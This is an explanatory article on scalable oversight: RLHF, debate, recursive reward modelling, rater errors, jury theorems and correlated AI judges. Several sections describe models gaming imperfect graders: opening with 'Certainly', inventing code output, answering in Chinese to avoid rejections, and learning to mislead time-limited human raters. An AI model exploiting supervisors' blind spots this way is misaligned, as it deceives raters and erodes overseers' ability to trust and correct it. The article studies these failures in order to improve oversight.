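# Scalable oversight with imperfect and varied human supervisors

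## How human judgement trains AI, and the supervisor each method assumes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check for themselves. The name also covers the methods proposed for doing it. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, partly on human judgements. A person rates a model's output, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what people approve. If the person cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, the algorithm rewards answers for looking sound. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the idea behind most of the proposed remedies, which is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

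A supervisor here is anyone whose judgement trains or checks an AI system. Researchers usually call a supervisor who compares outputs a rater, and one who decides an argument between two AI systems a judge. People who argue for each method tend to assume a single supervisor who is capable, careful, honest and well-meaning. The people who do the work are often contractors or crowd workers, and they vary in all four qualities.

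Raters also find the work hard. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, to judge 3,957 items of the kind that oversight involves, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three, deciding by plurality vote, got 62.5% right. The study kept only test sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday rating, but scalable oversight is meant for difficult items.

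### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that developers already use at scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game-players with it, without showing the learning system the true score. Their set-up has three parts:

1. The AI system acts, and software picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, one or two seconds long. A person marks the better clip of each pair, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
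2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It assigns each clip a number, the reward, and training adjusts the numbers until the clips that people preferred tend to score higher.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, trains the AI system to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

All three run at once, so people keep seeing the system's latest behaviour. With a language model, raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model usually rates behaviour in place of a person, so a small number of human judgements, including mistaken ones, can have a large effect on what the system learns. Raters saw less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

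Turning choices into numbers requires a theory of how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, sets out, every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and a judge prefers A to B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as *e* to the power *r*, where *r* is the reward, gives

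$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that A is chosen depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 88% when A's is higher by 2. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the chance, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

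Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B. The penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B. In the second case, training pulls the two rewards closer together, whether B was really better or the rater made a mistake.

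RLHF therefore assumes that all raters share one reward function and that their choices reveal it with some noise, which is greatest when two items are close in quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reads the Bradley–Terry formula this way, as a model of how a noisy or unreliable labeller answers. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to allow for more error than the formula does. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Each entry in their database held two clips and a preference but not who had answered, so raters who want different things end up sharing a single reward function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process,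 which seems about right.

### Debate

RLHF becomes unreliable when the rater cannot tell which of two answers is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system point out what the rater would miss. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, using a rule such as choosing the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

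Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer to that, it resigns. The judge only had to follow one line of argument to a point that was easy to settle, without having to think of the passport or compare beaches and temperatures. When both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the ones they left out, because either debater would have chosen a better line from the start if there were one.

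The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. In the analogy, a fast algorithm that answers true or false replaces the human judge. If this algorithm checks proposed solutions on its own, it can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Similarly, an amateur who can only count the final score of a Go game can still tell which of two professionals won.

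The algorithm in that proof has no prior opinions and never misreads the last statement. The judge in Irving and colleagues' one formal experiment was also a machine, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to an answer and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest answer won 88.9% of the time. This gain is not evidence of how well people would judge debates.

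Debate assumes that the judge will find true arguments more convincing than false ones. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might not. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and an honest debater's rebuttal may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The researchers suggested that majority votes, better selection of judges or practice might help. A judge who makes systematic errors is a harder case, because debaters can learn the pattern.

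### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping the reward model and giving the rater AI assistants. In this method, called recursive reward modelling, people use ordinary feedback to train an AI system on a simple task. That system then helps them evaluate the work of a more capable one, which can in turn help them evaluate the next.

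One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating its output directly would mean reading a whole novel for every judgement. Instead, AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the rater uses their reports to score the book. Each assistant's job is easier than writing a novel, and people also train the assistants by rating their work.

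Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Together, the assistants must also check every aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether the ending contradicts the opening chapter, training won't discourage the novel-writing system from producing such a contradiction. If all these conditions hold, the argument for trusting the top of the hierarchy resembles a proof by induction, in which each sound level supports the one above.

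That argument needs an evaluator who, with help, is right at every level. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from level to level. They considered only one system with one user and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that current scalable oversight protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, whereas in hard research experts will still disagree about some subtasks.

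Assistance can also make evaluators less accurate on the judgements it is meant to improve. Shi and colleagues showed some of their raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. On items that Sonnet had got wrong alone, committees with this help were right 20.6% of the time, against 36.7% for committees without it. The records do not establish that raters were assigned to the two conditions at random, and Sonnet was a general-purpose model, not trained as the kind of evaluation assistant Leike and colleagues had in mind. I don't think this result refutes recursive reward modelling, but the assumption that assistance improves evaluation clearly needs checking each time.

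### Competence, effort, honesty and motive

A supervisor can fall short of what these methods assume in competence, effort, honesty or motive. Competence is how well a supervisor who is trying can tell a good output from a bad one. Effort is how much of that competence the supervisor applies. Honesty is whether the supervisor reports their actual judgement, and motive is what they want from the judgement, such as pay, influence over the model or a pleasant answer.

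Suppose a user asks whether someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and advises asking a doctor. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and says an ordinary dose is fine. A is better, but four raters pick B.

- A schoolteacher reads both answers twice and finds B more convincing. She does not know how the drugs interact, so the failure is one of competence.
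- A pharmacist would have caught the error, but he glances at the screen for four seconds and clicks the longer answer. What he lacks is effort.
- A nurse reads both and knows that A is right. She believes that other raters reward every medical warning and have made the model timid, so she votes for B to pull it back. She wants a good model, and her report is false. This is a failure of honesty.
- A physiotherapist who takes warfarin himself reads carefully and knows the official advice. He scores answers by how glad he would be to receive them, and B is good news. He reports that preference truthfully, but his motive is wrong for the job.

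The four choices look identical in the training data, and each moves the reward model by the same amount, but they need different remedies. A drug reference would help the teacher but not the nurse. Test questions with known answers might catch the pharmacist, but the nurse could answer them correctly whenever she suspected a check. A clearer instruction to reward accuracy might be enough for the physiotherapist. The 10% allowance for random answers doesn't fit any of them well either, because all four have a reason to lean towards B, and the pharmacist will favour the longer answer next time too.

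These categories can overlap. If the pharmacist earns a fixed sum per comparison, he has a motive to rush. Low effort can also look like low competence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a rater short of time, attention or care may in effect see only part of what is on the screen. The distinction still matters in practice, because better pay for careful work could improve the pharmacist's labels but would not change the teacher's.

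### Judge quality as an empirical question

Only experiments on people can settle how often real supervisors fail in each way. Irving and Askell (2019) made this case early, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives way when someone exposes the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed gives the debaters a reason to reinforce it. They therefore guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but said this was only intuition. The middle ground might be wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

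AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. One would argue for the truth and the other would lie, on a question whose answer the experimenters knew and the judge did not. The aim was to measure whether honesty is the winning strategy, and a win over a clumsy liar is little evidence that honesty would beat a practised one.

They had tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, even the layperson who was present misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In a later debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges, including those who only read the transcript, identified the truthful side. Two informal debates are thin evidence, but they suggest that some errors that seem to be the judge's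 fault are caused by how the debate is set up.

Many of their open questions were about judging as a skill. They asked how good untrained people are at it, whether anyone can pick out the good judges, whether ability in one subject carries over to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it. Their model for a skilled judge was the "superforecaster", an amateur who predicts world events better than many professionals and improves with practice. AISI still builds its research questions on this list.

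Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint that Irving co-wrote, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- too little attention, and too few judgements per hour, for the amount there is to check
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise
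- checking that reaches only as far as the supervisor's own expertise

Limited expertise and weak counterfactual reasoning are mainly problems of competence, while limited attention relates to effort, although even a diligent rater has only so many hours. Bias is harder to classify. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, cites decades of research in which irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and arbitrary starting numbers skew their estimates, and careful people are affected too. Plural values are not a defect in a supervisor, since two raters could be faultless on all four properties and still disagree. None of the five bottlenecks covers deliberate misreporting, and a rater like the nurse could have ample expertise and attention.

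## Random, shared and adversarial errors

Two groups of raters with the same error rate can train very different models. The error rate matters less than whether raters make errors on the same questions and whether anyone places the errors on purpose.

A random error, such as clicking the wrong button, is independent of other raters' mistakes. Averaging over many raters removes it. A shared error is one that many raters make on the same questions, so averaging does not remove it. If all four raters in the ibuprofen example were schoolteachers who did not know how the drugs interact, adding four hundred more schoolteachers would not help. An adversarial error is a false judgement that someone makes deliberately where it will do the most damage.

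A rater's competence, effort, honesty and motive don't determine which of these kinds of error they make. For example, careless raters make random errors if they click at random, but shared errors if they all click the longer answer.

Random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. If raters reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, an answer that would have won 90% of its comparisons wins 74%. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two answers but still scores the better one higher, and collecting more comparisons makes the difference clearer. The verdicts lose all information about which answer is better only when raters reverse half of them.

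### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for pooling many judgements goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. It has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
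- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For *n* voters that chance is

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With nine raters who are each right 70% of the time, this comes to 90%.

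Even if raters vote in secret and never meet, their errors may not be independent, because the same misleading evidence, schooling or confusing instructions can influence all of them. If one rater gets a question wrong, that is some evidence that the question is misleading, and therefore that the others got it wrong too.

Suppose each of the nine raters is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. (The theory of debate also describes a judge's errors as a fraction of questions.) Each rater's average is still 70%. The majority is right 99% of the time on the easier questions but only about once in a thousand on the misleading ones. Overall it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more raters improves that very little.

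| Number of raters | Majority right if each rater is 70% accurate on every question | Majority right if each is 85% accurate on four fifths of questions and 10% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions, where a single rater would be right one time in ten and the majority almost never is.

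The 80% ceiling is an instance of a more general theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. As a group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which the voter is equally likely to be right or wrong. Condorcet's result still fails if each type of question is treated separately. Votes can be independent once the type is fixed, but voters are usually wrong on the misleading type, which violates the competence premise. According to the encyclopedia, independence and competence almost never hold together in realistic cases.

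### Contamination of a rater pool

In Condorcet's model, every voter tries to answer correctly. Statisticians call a pool contaminated when an unknown fraction of its members may give any answers at all, including coordinated lies. The contamination model sets no limits on how those members behave, so a method that works under it works even against the worst they could do.

How much harm adversarial raters can do depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose nine raters estimate how many hours a task would take a skilled person. Eight honest raters answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, which average 5. If the ninth answers 905, the mean of all nine becomes 105. The ninth rater can bring the mean to any value *M* by answering 9*M* − 40, and a single rater among nine thousand could also move the mean without limit.

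The median, the middle report when all nine are in order, stays at 5 whatever the ninth rater answers. At least five of any nine reports are at or above the median. If at most four raters are dishonest, at least one of those five reports is honest, so the median cannot exceed the highest honest report. By the same reasoning, it cannot fall below the lowest honest report.

Dishonest raters can still shift the median within the honest range. If they make up 10% of a large pool, they can push it to about the 56th percentile of the honest reports. At 40% they can push it to the 83rd, and at half or more the median is no longer guaranteed to stay within the honest range. Recruiting more raters does not reduce the shift if the dishonest fraction stays the same.

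Rating scales and yes-or-no votes limit the damage a dishonest rater can do, because they restrict the possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, a dishonest tenth of the pool can move the mean by at most 0.9 points. A majority vote is the median of a set of zeros and ones, and the same tenth can overturn it wherever fewer than about 56% of the honest raters are right. A clever adversary will therefore lie on the close questions and answer truthfully on the obvious ones, where a lie achieves nothing and might get them caught, so their overall error rate can be very low. Robust estimators for RLHF use the same principle as the median to fit reward models.

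Where errors occur also matters in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, cites a theoretical result that wrong rewards in just a few situations can make a learning system perform almost as badly as possible. A system that seeks reward will go to those situations if it can.

### How training seeks out errors

Shared errors can do the damage of adversarial ones without any adversary, because training favours whatever raters approve. A toy model makes the process easy to follow. Suppose a model's answers are of three types:

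- 50% are correct, and raters approve them 80% of the time.
- 49% are plainly wrong, and raters approve them 20% of the time.
- 1% are wrong but convincing, and raters approve them 95% of the time.

In each round of training, multiply each type's share by its approval rate, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Average approval |
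|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.4% | 4% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 82% |
| 20 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 86% |
| 30 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 92% |

In the first four rounds, training removes the plainly wrong answers and nearly doubles accuracy. After that, only correct answers and convincing errors remain, and the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, each round. By round 30, convincing errors outnumber correct answers about 3.5 to 1. Approval rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only approval would see steady progress.

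The raters and their habits stay the same throughout training. At the start, 79% of their verdicts are right and only about 1% approve a convincing error, so a check of the raters before training could easily miss the problem. By round 30, only 22% of their verdicts are right, because the model now mostly produces the answers that fool them.

This would not have happened if raters had approved all wrong answers at the same 20% rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this case mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*, treating training as a form of natural selection in which answers that earn above-average reward become more common. When a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the direction of learning depends only on *J*, the rate at which the grader approves right answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die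 out, and a noisier grader only slows this down. If *J* is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues also found that the direction of learning changed with the sign of *J* when they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs.

In the toy model, *J* falls from 0.58, which looks good, to −0.15 because the mix of wrong answers changes. If raters treated all wrong answers alike, a change in the mix would not affect *J*.

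Unlike answers in the toy model, real answers do not come in three fixed types. A language model also generalises, so learning one convincing trick may teach it others, whereas in the toy model, as in Rad and colleagues' theory, a type of answer that starts at zero stays there. The toy model also omits the penalty developers commonly apply when a model moves too far from its starting point, which can halt the process partway. Developers can also stop training early or collect new ratings from people who have learned to spot the trick. Finally, RLHF trains the system on scores from a reward model fitted to the raters' judgements, and the reward model adds errors of its own.

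The outcome also depends heavily on the assumption that people approve some wrong answers more often than correct ones. If raters approved convincing errors 80% of the time, the errors would stay at one for every fifty correct answers, and at 75% they would slowly disappear. So it matters whether such wrong answers exist for a given group of raters and whether training can find them.

### Experiments with faulty graders

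The clearest experiments use computer programs as graders, because researchers can control every error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect grader and introducing one kind of error at a time.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did consistently rejecting correct answers, even when the grader rejected every answer written in English. One model avoided those rejections by answering in Chinese.

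Consistently approving wrong answers was much worse. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and progress stalled. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The "python" trigger did more damage because the invented output replaced the arithmetic, whereas a response that opens with "Certainly" can still contain correct arithmetic.

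A comparison by Egashira and colleagues separates the effect of the kind of error from that of the error rate. They first had the grader accept wrong answers that were slightly above or below the correct one. They then halved this range, so that the grader accepted only the wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The narrower range contains strictly fewer errors, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

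Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey show how much random error training can tolerate. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30%. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the tasks were mostly mathematical.

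The evidence that training finds human raters' errors in this way is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people with limited time that the models' answers were right, without improving the answers. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier paper's code and found serious problems. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model was never given the story that the questions were about, and the model being trained was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they repeated only one of the original settings and used no human raters. They still accept that training on human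 approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the original experiment is weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice.

### AI judges as independent votes

One response is to add AI judges to the pool. They are cheap and do not get tired, and models from different companies might make different mistakes. If so, Condorcet's theorem would apply better to them than to people.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a demanding test of this idea in September and October 2026, reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two kinds of model that judge work, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, against a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria. Ordinary language models reason before giving a verdict, while decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer. One might expect judges that work so differently to make mistakes on different items.

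The models mostly failed on the same items. The researchers checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had judged the 84 items that Jev, one of the decision models, got wrong with the most confidence. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%, after allowing for each judge's general leaning on that criterion. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed rate was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. Juries that took the median verdict were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

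An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the human label. Where the data came from several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of a vague criterion. The overlap was absent on a set of learner essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicted. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether the overlap comes from similar training, overly literal reading, scoring conventions that the rubrics left out, or something else.

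Studies of other tasks point the same way. One way to measure the overlap is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In the earlier example with misleading questions, the correlation is 0.43, so nine raters provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found nearly the same result when nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes provided as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large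 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. But the comparison is biased in favor of people, because the study treats the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so any mistake that most of them share is counted as a correct answer.

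More capable models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more varied and still lower its accuracy. When the researchers added weaker open models to the three leading ones, the panel's effective number of votes roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, down from 93.3%.

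The effective number of votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a panel in which some judges shared a tendency to favour an answer because of its position on the page, and the errors occurred where that tendency mattered. The panel's apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while its majority became less reliable. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a model of two reviewers to show that the same record of who agreed with whom can result from shared errors or from one reviewer copying the other. Hiding the reviewers' verdicts from each other would stop the copying but not the shared errors.

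Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel against a small set of examples with trusted answers to find where its members fail together. This is sensible where such answers exist, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where they are scarce. A trusted set made up of easier questions may contain none of the misleading ones.

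## Disagreement, mistakes and the absence of an opinion

Counting a rater's errors requires a right answer, and many of the comparisons that raters make have none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses style and other factors in 356 words. The other takes 53 words and says that it depends on the person. Suppose most raters prefer the long answer and one picks the short one. Her choice could be any of four things:

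- A mistake: she misclicked or missed something, and would take the choice back if someone pointed it out.
- A difference of values: she understood the task and both answers, and she wants something different from an answer than the other raters do.
- A different reading of the instruction: asked for the more helpful answer, she took "helpful" to mean quick to use, while the others took it to mean informative. With a shared definition they would have agreed.
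- A non-attitude: she had no opinion and picked an answer because the task required one.

The vote looks the same in the training data in each case, but the developer should respond differently. A mistake should be corrected, an ambiguous instruction rewritten and a non-attitude discarded. If the raters' values differ, there is no error to fix, and the developer has to decide whose values the model should follow.

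### How often raters agree

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that the contractors whose ratings it used to train its early RLHF models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with the crowd workers who rated answers for its early models about 63% of the time, and called this agreement poor. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

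Instructions may explain part of the gap. OpenAI wrote detailed guidance for each task and answered questions in a shared chat, whereas Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI also screened its contractors, but that probably did not raise agreement, because a second group it hired without screening agreed more often, at 77.3%.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreement between contractors and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Taking the majority of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the contractors' mistakes had been independent, it would have risen to about 81%, so they probably disagreed with the researchers on some of the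 same pairs.

Recent figures are not much higher. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports more disagreement in MultiPref, the public set of about 10,000 comparisons that includes the necklace question. The two screened experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, but they used a five-point scale, which gives people more ways to differ than a simple choice does.

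Much disagreement between raters is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well. Crowd workers' scores can be noisier. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed how AI assistants behaved towards users. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the crowd's average, at 0.58.

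None of these rates shows why raters disagree. If each rater independently picks the less popular answer 16.4% of the time, two raters agree with probability 0.836² + 0.164², or 72.6%, which is OpenAI's figure. Very different groups of raters would produce the same number:

| Group of raters | Two raters agree | One rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes independent slips on 16% of pairs | 73% | 73% |
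| Nobody has an opinion on 55% of pairs, and everyone agrees on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| 16% of raters want the opposite of what the others want | 73% | 100% |
| 16% of raters read the instruction the opposite way | 73% | 100% |

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question to the same rater separates lasting differences between people from slips and non-attitudes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) puts this in a formula. For one question, let *D* be the chance that two answers differ, when the answers come either from two different people or from one person asked twice. Then

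$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If the two possible answers are coded as +1 and −1, each rater has an average answer over many repetitions, and *τ* is the variance of those averages across raters. If all raters have the same tendency and slip only at random, *τ* is zero, and they disagree with themselves as often as with each other. In the table's third group, the gap between these two rates of disagreement is 27 percentage points, so all of the disagreement is between people.

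Few preference datasets have the same person judge the same pair twice, and those that do offer only thin evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to build their reward model. People in this study agreed with themselves slightly less often than OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, but the tasks are too different to compare the two figures directly.

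Other raters are consistent in their own judgments but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two chatbot answers were. Their scores changed little when they saw the same pair again later in reverse order. But agreement between raters was weak for similarity of meaning (an alpha of 0.33) and much better for similarity of form (0.61). This pattern suggests that each rater may have a settled but personal idea of when two answers mean the same thing.

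### Mistakes and differences of value

Asking a supervisor the same question again catches misclicks but not mistakes that come from ignorance. The schoolteacher in the ibuprofen example would pick the same wrong answer a week later. We can test for this kind of mistake by giving her the missing fact and seeing whether she changes her vote.

Researchers can also check whether raters noticed the same things. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses social media posts that raters had labelled, for example as hateful or merely offensive, and in which they had highlighted the words that justified the label. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. They had evidently read the post but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The study had three raters per post and no information about who they were, so it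 could not establish whether they drew the line differently because of cultural background or personal habit.

Zhang and colleagues think that mistakes explain only a minority of disagreements in preference data. They found conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, after excluding pairs that all raters judged a tie or only slightly different. They read 50 of these conflicting pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%. A factual error or other fault in one of the answers was a likely cause in 14% and 24%.

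The researchers inferred these from the answers, without questioning the raters or asking them to judge again. Their list of causes does not include having no opinion. A rater with no opinion might well choose by length, and the researchers would then have recorded a preference about length. Choices involving faulty answers are also hard to interpret. A rater who prefers an answer with an error may have missed the error, which is a mistake, or may have noticed it and cared more about the rest of the answer, which is a difference of values.

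A difference of values should persist even with better information, a precise instruction and the passage of time. Expert disagreement often looks like this. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who assessed the safety of AI in mental health disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks and norms. However, such a framework usually includes beliefs about what helps patients, and those beliefs can be false. Two clinicians who disagree about whether a chatbot should challenge a distressed user may have different values, or one may be wrong about how challenging users affects them. An outcome study might show which explanation is right, but nobody can run one for every comparison.

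### Different readings of "helpful"

The word "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML on whether RLHF captures real preferences, to show the limits of asking raters the same question twice. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answer each time. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or looking for what psychologists call differential item functioning, where groups that otherwise answer alike split on one question, which suggests that they read that question differently.

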